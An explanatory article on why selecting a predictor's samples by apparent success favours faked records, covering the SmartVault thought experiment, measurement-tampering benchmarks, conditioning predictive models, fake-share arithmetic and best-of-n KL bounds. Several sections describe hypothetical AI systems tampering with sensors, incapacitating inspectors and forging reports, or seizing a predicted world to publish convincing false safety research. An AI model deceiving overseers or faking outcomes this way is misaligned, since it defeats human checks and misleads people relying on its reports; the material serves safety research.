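# Selecting a predictor's samples by apparent success, and why it favours faked outcomes

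## Predicted records and the outcomes they report

A predictor is a model that assigns probabilities to observations, such as the next frame from a camera, tomorrow's reading on a thermometer, or the next word of a document. Sampling a predictor means drawing a possible continuation at random in proportion to those probabilities. Large language models work this way, as do the video "world models" that robotics researchers use to preview the results of a robot's movements. Users can usually draw several samples and keep one in which things appear to have gone well, such as one where the program passes its tests or the robot lifts the cup.

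The user sees a record in each sample, which is the image, measurement or report that the predicted course of events would leave behind. The outcome is what actually happens in that course of events, and the record can misrepresent it. Choosing samples whose records show success therefore favours samples in which things went well, but also samples in which the record is false. How strongly it favours false records depends on how common they were before selection and on how the user selects.

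### A diamond, a camera and a screen

The standard illustration comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault that holds a diamond and is full of sensors and actuators. An AI system runs the actuators, and many of the action sequences open to it are too complicated for a person to follow. The system is built around a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a candidate action sequence, and outputs what the camera will show if the system carries out that sequence. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good. Another model learns to imitate their judgments, and a search procedure then looks for actions whose predicted footage scores well.

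*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which, under one sequence of actions, a thief takes a diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond on its pedestal. Under another sequence, the thief never gets in and the camera films the diamond itself. The predicted images are identical, so nobody who looks only at them can tell whether the diamond was stolen.

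The predictor is correct here, because it forecasts what the camera will show, and the camera would show a diamond. Christiano and colleagues argue that a model which forecasts the footage correctly must in some sense "know" about the tampering, because otherwise it could not predict what the camera shows once the camera is no longer filming the room. They simplify such a model to a Bayesian network, a web of variables in which each depends on others. Some variables are coarse, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and some are very fine, such as the voltage on a particular wire. The model infers all of these from the actions and the earlier footage, then computes the later footage from them. The theft is therefore represented in the inferred variables but does not appear in the predicted footage.

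Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to install many independent cameras and other sensors, perhaps watching one another, but they do not want to depend on this against a system that can find very sophisticated plans. They also count a human inspector as a sensor, and in their worst case the system incapacitates the inspector and writes the inspection report itself.

A record can also be false when no thief has tampered with it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a weather station whose wind gauge has jammed and now always reads "no wind". A model that predicts the station's reports would be right to predict "no wind" even in a gale. If someone wanted a calm day, that prediction would falsely indicate success.

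### Conditioning on what the record shows

Users can also ask a predictor for a particular kind of sample by asking what else would be observed, given a certain observation. Hubinger and colleagues call this an observation conditional. A user would like to condition on a diamond being in the vault, but can condition only on the camera showing one. The user can condition on facts about the world only indirectly, to the extent that the observations imply them.

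Under such a condition, a good predictor infers which states of the world most likely produced the observation. If someone digs up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was very probably there yesterday. The inference depends heavily on what information the model already has. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a man who leaves the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he wants to be near his family, while a model with a record of his childhood there might infer an earthquake. Similarly, the condition "the camera shows a diamond" returns a mixture of worlds where the diamond is safe and worlds where the camera is filming a screen, weighted by how probable the model makes each. Drawing many samples and discarding those with no diamond in the picture imposes the same condition but takes more work.

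Hubinger and colleagues identify a language model's "camera" with the process that collected its training data. Events lead people to write things, and some of that writing reaches the internet. A scraper copies part of it, and filtering and formatting turn the copy into training text. The model predicts the text this process produces, so a statement in a sample that experts have confirmed a result is predicted text about experts. Labels such as a web address or a date narrow down the source, but they are also observations, and someone could have faked them or entered them incorrectly.

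In a small trial, Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, then OpenAI's current model, the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that there is no single solution. When they put "ARC Technical Report" in front of the heading, the model claimed to present a full solution. (ARC is the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and his co-authors developed the vault example.) Hubinger and colleagues could not tell whether this text was the model's best attempt at a solution or just what such a document would sound like.

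Robotics has a version of this. *Direct Experience World-Model Optimization* (2026) applies a method to a model of video and actions. Training attaches a success or failure label to the task description, and at execution time the user steers the model towards "success". The label is also a record of the outcome, so if the labelling procedure marked some failed attempts as successes, steering towards "success" would lead the model to reproduce those failures too.

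The obvious remedy is to ask the model about the outcome directly, since it seems to contain the information, but getting it to answer honestly is an unsolved problem, known as eliciting latent knowledge. Training on questions whose answers people can check is not enough, because an honest model and a model that gives whatever answer a human would accept score equally well on those questions. Friedl and colleagues formalise this argument, proving that no training method that relies only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem does not rule out methods that examine a model's internals, or methods that usually work.

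*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes rewriting the training data so that most ordinary sources appear as "someone claimed x", with the plain statement "x" reserved for direct measurements, proofs and hypotheses about the world. A user could then ask for the probability of x itself. The paper sets out what this rewriting must achieve but does not yet supply an algorithm for it, so someone who samples a predictor today still has to work from records.

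### Where false successes come from

A false success is a sample that looks successful but is not. It can result from a faked record, an error by the predictor or an error by the evaluator (the person, program or model that judges the record). These causes require largely different remedies.

With a faked record, something in the predicted world makes a failure look like a success. If someone carried out the chosen actions and then checked the real camera, they would see what the predictor had forecast, so this check would not reveal the failure.

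The same check would work for a predictor error, because the forecast itself is wrong. *MiraBench* (2026), a set of tests for robot world models, includes a case in which a humanoid robot fails to lift a milk carton. The instruction specified the failure, but the predicted video shows the robot grasping and lifting the carton, with no visual flaw. The model probably generates the usual ending because it saw mostly successful attempts in training.

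World models often predict success for actions that fail. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, altered the actions in successful robot demonstrations, ran the altered actions to see which failed, and asked world models to predict the results. A model fine-tuned on the official data gave success-like values to about 80% of 484 failures from one simulated test set, and its values for failures and successes were nearly indistinguishable. The researchers also compared predicted images with real ones on a physical robot arm. For 90% of the failures there, a model trained only on successes predicted images that were closer to the successful picture.

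Better training reduces such errors. Xu and colleagues cut the 80% to between 30% and 43% by also training on failures they had verified by execution. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) describes a training method that makes predicted videos respond to small changes in a robot's actions the way real videos do. On one real-robot set-up, the method raised the correlation between success rates in the model and in reality from 0.47 to 0.79.

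An evaluator error occurs when the record contains a sign of failure but the evaluator misses it, such as a reflection on the edge of the screen that a more attentive viewer would have caught. It can be hard to distinguish from a predictor error. In *Beyond Visual Quality*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had a robot model propose up to 16 actions at each of 48 decision points in simulated kitchen tasks, with a predicted image of each action's result. Choosing at random succeeded 68.9% of the time, and choosing with knowledge of the real results would have succeeded 79.2% of the time. Choosing by scores based on the predicted images closed little of that gap. Yuan and colleagues leave open whether the images failed to show which actions would work or the scores failed to reflect what the images showed.

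A predictor that made no errors would still produce faked records, and might even produce more of them than a crude one. After the theft, an accurate model would forecast a record that shows the diamond. A model that had never learned how a screen affects what a camera records would forecast an empty pedestal, and the user would reject the plan for the right reason.

### What people do with the sample they keep

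The simplest use is to read a document from the sample, such as a proof, a research report or a piece of code. If the document is false, the harm depends on what the reader does with it.

Another use of a predictor is to choose an action by its predicted record, as in the SmartVault. Yuan and colleagues study a present-day form, in which the robot samples several actions, compares their imagined results and executes the one that looks most promising. If the chosen record shows a faked success, the user carries out the actions that lead to the fake, and the screen goes up in the real vault. Predictor errors also do damage, because a search over many candidates tends to favour actions whose results the model overrates, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns. Hubinger and colleagues accept that planning directly with a predictor would probably require access to its latent knowledge. They are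 interested in other uses of a predictor, mainly reading documents.

People also train on selected samples. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) describes one system that fine-tunes a planner on preferences built from imagined robot runs, and another that uses simulated successes and near misses to improve a planner and a video simulator together. If a false success enters such a training set, the next model learns to repeat it.

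### Measuring the selection

Selection takes a few standard forms. Filtering keeps the samples whose records pass a yes-or-no test. Best-of-n draws n samples and keeps the one with the highest score. Selection can also be repeated, using the samples selected in each round as training data or as a new starting point for the next.

Selecting samples by apparent success runs into Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy. A picture of a diamond is good evidence of a diamond as long as nobody uses the picture to choose plans. Once somebody does, they will also choose plans that produce the picture without a diamond.

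We can measure how hard a user has selected by comparing the distribution of samples after selection with the base distribution before it. A simple measure is the largest factor by which selection raises the probability of any sample. Quantilizers, which pick at random from a top fraction of the base distribution, work by capping this factor. The other common measure is KL divergence, which is the average, over samples from the new distribution, of the natural logarithm of each sample's new probability divided by its old one. It is measured in nats and is zero when selection leaves the distribution unchanged.

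OpenAI's 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law* uses KL divergence to measure how much optimization a user has done. In a special case it gives, where the user keeps the first sample that passes a test, the KL divergence is the negative logarithm of the probability of passing. This is about 3 nats if one sample in twenty passes, and about 6.9 if one in a thousand does. It doesn't measure quality, so a test that only real diamonds pass and a test that only screens pass give the same KL divergence if their pass rates are equal.

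To assess quality, let g be the probability that a sample from the base distribution is a genuine success, meaning that its record looks successful and its outcome is successful. Let f be the probability that the sample is a faked success, meaning that something in the predicted world makes the record look successful although the outcome is not. If the predictor and the evaluator make no errors, a sample looks successful with probability g + f. If the predictor is accurate, f is the rate at which such fakes would really occur under the conditions the user has set, so further training on prediction will not lower it.

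*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) includes a dataset that gives g and f concrete values. It consists of short Python programs in which the vault is a list containing a diamond object. A robber and a protector each run some code, and three measurements then give the vault's greatest shine, greatest hardness and printed description. In one program the robber removes the diamond, a rock of equal hardness stays behind, and altered code makes the vault return the right shine and description, so all three measurements pass. Roger and colleagues call such a case a fake positive, and a case where the measurements pass and the diamond is there a real positive. In the part of the training data where tampering can occur, 40% of the programs are real positives and 10% are fake positives, so g = 0.4 and f = 0.1. Roger and colleagues set these proportions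 by hand and kept the share of fakes low because they do not expect many in reality.

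## How a pass-or-fail filter raises the share of faked successes

In the vault programs that Roger and colleagues built, 40% of programs are genuine successes (g = 0.4) and 10% are faked ones (f = 0.1). Half of the programs therefore pass all three measurements, and the fake share among those is 0.1 / (0.4 + 0.1), or one in five. The same calculation works for any pass-or-fail filter that preserves the base distribution's ratio of genuine to faked successes. Filtering whole samples preserves this ratio, but some faster methods change it.

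### Filtering and conditioning

Suppose a user draws samples one at a time and stops at the first whose record passes a test. Let P(s) be the base probability of a particular passing sample s, and let p be the probability that a random draw passes. The user keeps s on the kth draw if the first k − 1 draws fail and the kth is s, which has probability (1 − p)^(k−1) × P(s). Summing over all k gives P(s)/p. This is also the probability of s given that a sample passes, so filtering produces the same distribution as an observation conditional. *VOW* (2026), a paper on watermarks in generated text, proves a slightly more general version, in which the sampler accepts some draws only part of the time.

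Statisticians call this procedure rejection sampling. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) treats it as the standard exact method for making a language model obey a constraint, such as the grammar of a programming language. It is wasteful because fewer than 1% of samples pass in many such tasks.

To avoid the waste, many systems check the text while the model is writing it, and block any word after which no passing text could follow. This changes the ratio of genuine to faked successes. Suppose a model opens a report with one of two sentences, each half the time. After the first sentence, 90% of continuations pass the test, all of them genuine. After the second, 1% pass, all of them faked. If a user filters finished reports, about 1.1% of those that pass are faked. A word-by-word filter would allow the second sentence, because a passing report can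 still follow it, and would then force the model into one of the rare fakes, so half of its reports would be faked. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) warns of such re-weighting when a checker approves text piece by piece.

Parys and colleagues avoid the problem by recording each dead end and lowering the probability of the paths that lead to it by exactly the amount lost. In some of their tests, an older exact method still rejected more than 99% of samples after 1,000 draws, while theirs rejected 70% to 95% after 100. Their sampler reaches the same distribution as plain filtering, so it produces the same share of faked successes with less computation.

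Training can also impose a condition. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a reward that is 1 when a cat appears in the camera frame and 0 otherwise, and they equate maximizing it with conditioning on a cat in the frame. They are unsure how often fine-tuning actually turns a predictor into a conditioned version of itself. Fine-tuned models often end up producing only one kind of high-reward output, in which case either none or all of the outputs could be fakes. The calculation below is most reliable for literal filtering.

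### The fake share

With an error-free predictor and test (a later section takes up tests that err), the pass rate is g + f, and

fake share = f / (g + f).

The filter multiplies the probability of every passing sample by the same factor, 1/(g + f), where g and f are the base probabilities of genuine and faked success. The ratio of faked to genuine successes therefore stays the same. Both become more common because the filter removes the visible failures, which usually make up most of the base distribution.

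Suppose 1% of samples genuinely reach a goal and another 0.1% are faked successes. Out of 100,000 samples, 1,000 are genuine successes, 100 are fakes and 98,900 visibly fail. The filter keeps 1,100 samples, of which 9.1% are fakes. If the goal were a hundred times harder, only 0.01% of samples would genuinely reach it. With fakes as likely as before, the 100,000 samples would contain 10 genuine successes and 100 fakes, so fakes would make up 90.9% of the samples that pass.

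| Genuine successes (g) | Faked successes (f) | Pass rate | Average draws until one passes | Fake share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 50% | 2 | 20% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 91 | 9.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 500 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.11% | 909 | 90.9% |

The average number of draws is also the factor by which the filter raises each passing sample's probability, so it measures selection strength. The fake share depends instead on the ratio of f to g. It is larger in the first row, which has the vault programs' proportions and a factor of only 2, than in the second row, where the factor is 91.

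Drawing more samples does not change that ratio. With g = 1% and f = 0.1%, a user who draws 100 samples has a 67% chance that at least one passes, and a user who draws 500 has a 99.6% chance. For both of them, the first sample that passes is a fake with probability 9.1%. (Choosing the best-looking of several passing samples is different, because it replaces the pass-or-fail test with a score.)

Keeping more samples adds risk if a single fake can do serious harm. Hubinger and colleagues point out that if each sample independently has probability p of coming from a deceptive AI, a user can expect to meet one after about 1/p samples. At a fake share of 9.1%, that is about 11 kept samples. They note that taking more samples adds no risk if the predictor is already certain whether deceptive AIs are behind the records and only the user is in doubt, because then either all of the samples are fakes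 or none are.

How much a harder goal raises the fake share depends on whether f stays the same, which depends on the kind of fake. A screen in front of the camera can show a large diamond as easily as a small one, and someone who forges a test report can write in any result. But a jammed wind gauge produces false reports of calm and never of a gale, so f is zero for a user who wants a gale. If g and f both fell a hundredfold as the goal got harder, the fake share would not change.

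The pass rate can never drop below f, because fakes always pass. If a user makes a goal harder in steps and the pass rate falls and then levels off, one explanation is that most of the remaining passes are fakes. A user who instead writes the condition into a prompt doesn't get this clue, because a one-in-a-million condition is as easy to type as a likely one.

### Improbable conditions and manipulated worlds

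*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (Lucassen and Hubinger, 2022) describes a case in which f does not fall. A user who wants research on AI safety prompts a very capable predictor with invented news reports and press statements from a world where everyone agreed to work on the problem, followed by the title of a research overview. The predictor has to infer how that world came about. People may have reached the agreement on their own, or a misaligned AI may have taken over the predicted world and staged the events. The AI would do this because it expects people elsewhere to simulate worlds like this one and wants them to read and trust what it writes.

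A world is natural if no such AI exists in it, and x is the probability that the user's condition comes true in a natural world. Lucassen and Hubinger assume that a manipulator can anticipate any condition the user will set and make it come true with probability close to 1. By Bayes' rule, imposing the condition multiplies the odds of a manipulated world by about 1/x.

Suppose the predictor starts with odds of 1 to 10,000 that the world is manipulated. A condition with a natural probability of one in a thousand multiplies these odds by 1,000, which makes them 1 to 10, a probability of 9.1%. A one-in-a-million condition makes them 100 to 1, or 99%. This is the fake-share formula again, with x in place of g and the prior probability of manipulation in place of f. The condition doesn't have to mention AI, because its improbability alone produces the shift.

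Whether a risk is worth taking depends on the alternatives. Lucassen and Hubinger count every manipulated sample as fatal and every natural one as a success. Under these assumptions, they advise never using a condition whose probability is below the prior odds of manipulation multiplied by the odds of succeeding some other way. If the prior odds of manipulation are 1 to 10,000 and another plan has an even chance of working, the limit is 1 in 10,000. At that limit, a sample is as likely to be manipulated as natural. They would stay well above it, because working close to it would take extraordinary confidence in one's forecasts.

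The relevant probabilities are the predictor's, which may differ greatly from the user's. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a user who conditions on a nuclear war because it would slow AI development. If the predictor has learned enough about international politics to assign such a war an extremely low probability, the condition is much more dangerous than the user thinks.

A predictor's explanation for an impressive record also changes as the world changes. Hubinger and colleagues compare conditioning on an exceptionally strong game of chess in 1990 and in 2022. In 1990 the likeliest explanation was two exceptional human players, whereas by 2022 a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a computer. The chess game is genuine either way, but a record such as a full solution to the problem of making AI safe, dated one year from now, could be false, because a deceptive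 AI might publish a convincing but false solution to manipulate its readers. Hubinger and colleagues argue that conditioning on output beyond what people were likely to produce by themselves makes such sources more probable.

A commenter on Jermyn's *Conditioning Generative Models* (2022) made a more general version of this argument. If we know that the present world is safe, a future that is unlikely given that present will get more of its probability from other pasts, and the commenter suspected that those pasts are almost always dangerous. Jermyn asked why an AI steering the world through strange events should be a more likely explanation than people happening to do something strange. The question is fair because the argument requires manipulation to be more likely than all the natural explanations combined, and a low x does not establish this without some estimate of the prior.

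Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a predictor might find a milder explanation for unusually good safety research dated today. It could infer a world in which the field is further along, and predict what people in that world would write. In the formula, x has to include every natural way the condition could come about. A user who imagines the rest of the world unchanged will leave some of these out and so overestimate the danger. The footnote suggests that such explanations could limit how low a probability the model assigns to the condition.

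There is little evidence from actual models. Hubinger and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write an article on the future of AI, and it ended by saying that "an AI writer" had written it. When they asked for the author at the start of the article, the model gave a human name. The text it had generated may have led the model to predict an AI author, but its fine-tuning could also have trained it to describe itself as an AI. As a more direct test, they proposed giving a model increasingly unlikely premises (GPU production has fallen; all AIs have spontaneously melted; it is currently ancient Greece) and observing how its predictions change.

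### If the manipulator has to guess

This result depends largely on the assumption that a manipulator can meet any condition. In a comment on Lucassen and Hubinger's post, Jermyn objected that if the manipulator must guess the condition, and guesses right with probability p, the odds of manipulation are multiplied by p/x instead of 1/x. That factor could easily be less than 1, in which case meeting the condition would be evidence against manipulation. Jermyn suggested choosing the condition at random. With ten equally good strategies to choose from, p would be at most 0.1, and there might be a thousand weather patterns that would each push the simulated world's politics in a useful direction.

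Lucassen replied with an example. If an event that would give the user what they want has a natural probability of 1/4, conditioning on it multiplies the odds of manipulation by 4. Now suppose there are four such events and the user picks one at random to condition on. A manipulator guesses correctly 1/4 of the time, which equals the natural probability, so the odds do not change. But the events must be mutually exclusive, or the manipulator could arrange all of them without guessing. Four mutually exclusive events with probability 1/4 each cover every possibility, so one of them was going to happen anyway, and the user would have got the same help from an unconditioned sample.

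Lucassen then gave each of the four events a natural probability of 1/8, so half the time none of them happens. The manipulator still guesses correctly 1/4 of the time, and the odds of manipulation double. But the user could have conditioned on "one of these four events happens", which has a natural probability of 1/2. A manipulator can always satisfy that, so the odds double here too, and randomising is no better than using this weaker condition.

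The same holds for any number of events. Suppose there are k mutually exclusive events, each with natural probability x, and one is chosen at random. A manipulator guesses the chosen event with probability 1/k, so conditioning on that event happening multiplies the odds by 1/(kx). Conditioning on at least one of the k events happening, which has natural probability kx, multiplies the odds by the same factor. If each of Jermyn's thousand weather patterns had a probability of one in 10,000, either method would multiply the odds by 10.

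Jermyn accepted the argument and concluded that users should choose the least specific condition that achieves their goal. Lucassen agreed but wanted a more rigorous proof before giving up on randomisation, in case it helps in more complicated situations.

The reply does not defend the assumption that a manipulator can bring about whatever it correctly guesses. Hubinger and colleagues concede that real manipulators would not always know the condition or be able to fake it exactly, and that either failure would help the user. If a manipulator met a one-in-a-thousand condition only 10% of the time, the odds would rise by a factor of 100 instead of 1,000. However, making the condition ten times less probable would cancel that benefit.

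### How specific a condition should be

Lucassen and Hubinger likewise advise in the post against putting specific mechanisms into the condition. Thinking through mechanisms helps planners estimate how likely a plan is to work, but including them in the condition makes it less probable for no benefit. One of their examples is a published solution that persons X, Y and Z have approved with high confidence. If the approval of any three competent researchers would do, naming three makes the condition less probable without making the solution any better. Jermyn's post broadens conditions by joining acceptable alternatives with "or", which leaves the predictor to fill in whichever is most probable. The condition must still be sufficient, because a test broad enough for any plausible-looking paper to pass will select papers that are of little use.

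Hubinger and colleagues give advice that appears to point the opposite way. To keep a predictor from writing a parody of a safety textbook, they recommend conditioning on more observations, which makes the condition more specific. Examples include the book's appearance on several days other than April 1st, news coverage from reliable outlets, and cryptographically signed endorsements from researchers.

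By Bayes' rule, adding a detail to the condition multiplies the odds of a fake by the probability of that detail in a faked success, divided by its probability in a genuine one. Suppose half of genuine textbooks would come with signed endorsements and only 1% of parodies would. Requiring endorsements then divides the odds of a parody by 50. But a manipulator who can forge endorsements will always supply them, so the same requirement doubles the odds of manipulation. A user should therefore add a detail only if it is less likely to appear in the fakes that worry them than in genuine successes. No detail meets that condition if the manipulator can produce any record.

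One prompt in Jermyn's post shows both cases. The predictor has to continue an interview with "Alice", who calls herself the world's best alignment researcher and may be competent, overconfident, or a hostile AI. Jermyn adds to the prompt that Alice has solved 47 open problems, and that three proof-checking programs and seven respected researchers have confirmed the solutions. This makes it very unlikely that Alice is an overconfident human, but she could still be a hostile AI that has taken over the predicted world and manipulated the programs and the researchers.

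Jermyn's remedy is to begin the interview by asking Alice for some of the proofs and to check them in the real world. A proof that passes a sound checker is valid no matter who wrote it, whereas the endorsements are only predicted records. This works for mathematics, but Hubinger and colleagues doubt that it extends much further, because people know how to formally verify almost nothing else they would want from a powerful AI, and the verifier itself may be flawed.

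A condition can also be stricter than necessary because it demands more than the predictor can produce. A predictor that cannot write a full solution to a problem will not write one just because the prompt says that one follows, but such a prompt still makes it more likely to predict a malign author. Hubinger and colleagues suggest listing conditions from likely to unlikely, measuring the quality of the resulting samples, and stopping where it no longer improves. The measurement would have to use evidence beyond the record that the condition refers to, because manipulated samples could appear to keep improving after genuine ones had stopped.

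## What taking the best of n samples adds

A pass-or-fail filter doesn't rank the samples that pass, whereas best-of-n keeps only the sample whose record scores highest. The score may be a person's rating, the number of tests a program passes, or the output of a reward model, which predicts how people would rate a text. With WebGPT, a model that answers questions by browsing the web, OpenAI found that taking the best of just 4 answers significantly increased how often people preferred the model's answers, and that the best of 64 beat a version of the model trained by reinforcement learning.

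The share of fakes after a filter depends only on the ratio of f to g, but after taking the best of n samples it also depends on n and on how the fakes score.

### The distribution after selection

For a sample s, let F(s) be the probability that a fresh draw from the base distribution scores no higher than s. A sample with F(s) = 0.99 scores at least as high as 99% of draws. Suppose for now that two draws never tie. The user keeps s if it turns up among the n draws and the other n − 1 all score lower. It can turn up in any of n positions, and the others all score lower with probability F(s)^(n−1), so

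density of s after selection = n × F(s)^(n−1) × base density of s.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove this for continuous distributions of scores. The formula is slightly different for a language model, because it can write the same text twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show that the best of n draws is then s with probability F(s)^n − F⁻(s)^n, where F⁻(s) is the probability that a draw scores lower than s. The first term is the probability that all n draws score no higher than s, and the second is the probability that they all score lower.

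The multiplier n × F(s)^(n−1) falls steeply as a sample's rank drops. At n = 10, a sample at the very top becomes 10 times as likely, one at the 90th percentile 3.9 times as likely, and the median sample about one-fiftieth as likely. At n = 100, only the top 4.5% of samples become more likely, and at n = 1,000, only the top 0.7%.

The multiplier depends on how the samples rank, not on how large their scores are, so a fake with a very high score gains no more than one that barely outranks everything else. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) describe a way to train a model to imitate best-of-n. They conjecture that using ranks makes their method harder to exploit than ordinary reinforcement learning on a reward model, where the size of the score matters. Using ranks does not help if the fakes really do rank first.

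### No outcome becomes more than n times likelier

Since F(s) is at most 1, the multiplier is at most n. The bound also holds when there are ties, because the multiplier for discrete outputs can be written as a sum of n terms, each between 0 and 1 (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*).

The same bound holds for whole classes of samples, such as fakes. The user can end up with a fake only if at least one of the n draws is a fake, and the probability of that is at most n × f, where f is the probability that a single draw is a fake. This holds for any score, even one an adversary designed. If one in a million samples is a fake, the best of 1,000 is a fake at most 0.1% of the time.

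The bound also limits the benefit. If a genuine success has a base probability of one in 10,000, taking the best of 1,000 samples can raise that to at most 10%, however good the score is.

### The worst case

Suppose that every faked success outscores everything else. Then the user selects a fake whenever the n draws include one. All n draws avoid fakes with probability (1 − f)^n, so

chance of selecting a fake = 1 − (1 − f)^n.

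The table uses the earlier example, where 1% of samples are genuine successes and 0.1% are fakes, and assumes that genuine successes outscore visible failures.

| n | Selects a fake | Selects a genuine success | Selects a visible failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 98.9% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 89.5% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 57.4% | 33.1% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 36.8% | under 0.01% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | under 0.01% | practically 0% |

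Up to n = 100, the chance of a fake stays close to the bound of n × f, and it passes one half at n = 693. The chance of a genuine success rises at first and then falls sharply, because with enough draws there is nearly always a fake that scores higher.

A pass-or-fail filter takes the first passing sample, which keeps the fake share at 9.1% here. Best-of-n takes a fake whenever the draws include one, and 1,000 draws include at least one 63% of the time. Ranking accounts for the whole difference, because if the score were only "pass" or "fail" and the user broke ties at random, best-of-1,000 would also give 9.1%.

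Other rankings give very different results. If fakes and genuine successes had the same distribution of scores, 9.1% of the apparent successes would be fakes at any n. If every genuine success outscored every fake, the best of 1,000 would be a fake about 0.003% of the time. The next section covers which ranking is realistic.

A higher top score doesn't help detect fakes, since the highest of n scores tends to rise with n whatever the samples are like. Beirami and colleagues prove that the best of n samples outscores a fresh draw at most n/(n + 1) of the time. Going from 100 samples to 1,000 therefore raises that limit only from 99.0% to 99.9%, while the worst-case chance of selecting a fake rises from 9.5% to 63%.

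Schweisthal and colleagues observed a milder version on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They sampled 512 answers per problem from each of three language models, across 1,319 problems, and used a reward model to choose among them. As n grew, the score of the chosen answer kept rising, but the share of chosen answers that were correct peaked and then fell. These failures came from the reward model's errors, not from tampering with a record, but selection works the same way for any false success that scores well.

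### Measuring best-of-n in nats

KL divergence, the average logarithm of the factor by which selected samples have gained probability, has a simple form for best-of-n. The logarithm of the multiplier is log n + (n − 1) × log F(s). Over the samples that best-of-n selects, log F(s) averages −1/n. The KL divergence is therefore

log n − (n − 1)/n,

which comes to 1.4 nats at n = 10, 3.6 at n = 100 and 5.9 at n = 1,000.

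A filter that passed exactly the top 1/n of samples would have a KL divergence of log n. OpenAI's post on Goodhart's law explains that best-of-n does roughly the same thing. For large n, the KL divergence of best-of-n is about 1 nat lower, because the best of n samples falls outside the top 1/n about 37% of the time.

According to the post, best-of-n is suitable only for small amounts of optimization because the formula grows with the logarithm of n. On tasks such as summarization, OpenAI could typically reach about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the true objective began to decline. Best-of-n would need around 60,000 samples to reach 10 nats.

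The post also warns that "not all nats are equal", because best-of-n gets more improvement out of a small KL budget than reinforcement learning does. The same number of nats can also produce different shares of fakes. The filter in the example passes 1.1% of samples, which corresponds to 4.5 nats, and 9.1% of the samples it passes are fakes. Best-of-246 also comes to 4.5 nats, but in the worst case it selects a fake 22% of the time.

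### The formula is an upper bound

Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is only an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n. Many earlier papers had treated it as exact, including *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022).

Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Best-of-n returns the better output with probability 1 − 1/2^n. This at most doubles that output's probability, however large n is, so the true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. Once the draws almost always include the better output, more draws barely change the result. The formula, however, gives 1.4 nats at n = 10 and grows without limit.

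OpenAI's post gives the formula on the condition that no single output has positive probability. Language models do not strictly meet this condition, since every text they can write has some probability. Beirami and colleagues show that if no output has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the KL divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. This error is negligible for long texts, where δ is tiny. For example, if δ is one in a billion and n is 1,000, the error is at most 0.002 nats.

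The error becomes large when n far exceeds one divided by the probability of the top-scoring output. When the researchers tested Google's Gemma 9B model, the formula was already loose at around 20 samples for the prompt "What is the capital of France?", to which the model has few likely answers. Their proposed estimate, which uses the base probability of the selected output, stayed close to the true value in their tests.

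In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) proves the bound in a different way that also covers continuous outputs. The formula is exact if each output has its own score and the scores follow a continuous distribution.

The correction means some published comparisons overstated how far best-of-n had moved a model from its base distribution. The chance of selecting a fake is still 1 − (1 − f)^n in the worst case.

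### How a small KL divergence can hide a rare outcome

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if a procedure raises one rare outcome from probability q to a larger but still small probability α, and otherwise leaves the model unchanged, the KL divergence is about α × log(α/q). Raising a one-in-a-million outcome to 1% gives a divergence of about 0.09 nats, less than half the 0.19 nats for best-of-2. The divergence is small because the logarithm turns the 10,000-fold increase in probability into 9.2, and the average gives that value a weight of only 1%.

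Taking the best of n samples can multiply an outcome's probability by at most n, so best-of-2 can at most double it. This bound is a much stronger guarantee than the KL divergence that goes with it. Best-of-10 has a KL divergence of at most 1.4 nats and can raise the probability of a fake from 0.1% to at most 1.0%. The KL divergence alone doesn't rule out a rise to 29%, which another procedure with the same 1.4 nats, such as reinforcement learning under a KL limit, could produce.

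Even within best-of-n, an output can become much more likely while adding little to the KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues consider a model with five possible outputs, where the highest-scoring one has a probability of one in 10,000 and the other four are equally likely. At n = 100, best-of-n almost always selects the second-best output, and the KL divergence is about 1.4 nats. The top output is now selected 1% of the time, 100 times as often as in a single sample, but contributes less than 0.05 nats. At n = 10,000, it is selected 63% of the time. If that output were a fake, a user watching the KL divergence would have seen it almost level off before the fake became the most common selection.

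Kwa and colleagues also prove a more extreme result for heavy-tailed scores, where very high scores are rare but not exponentially rare. A distribution can then have an average score as high as one likes while its KL divergence from the base is arbitrarily close to zero. Such a distribution shifts a small probability, c/t, onto scores above a very high threshold t. This raises the average by about c, and the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows.

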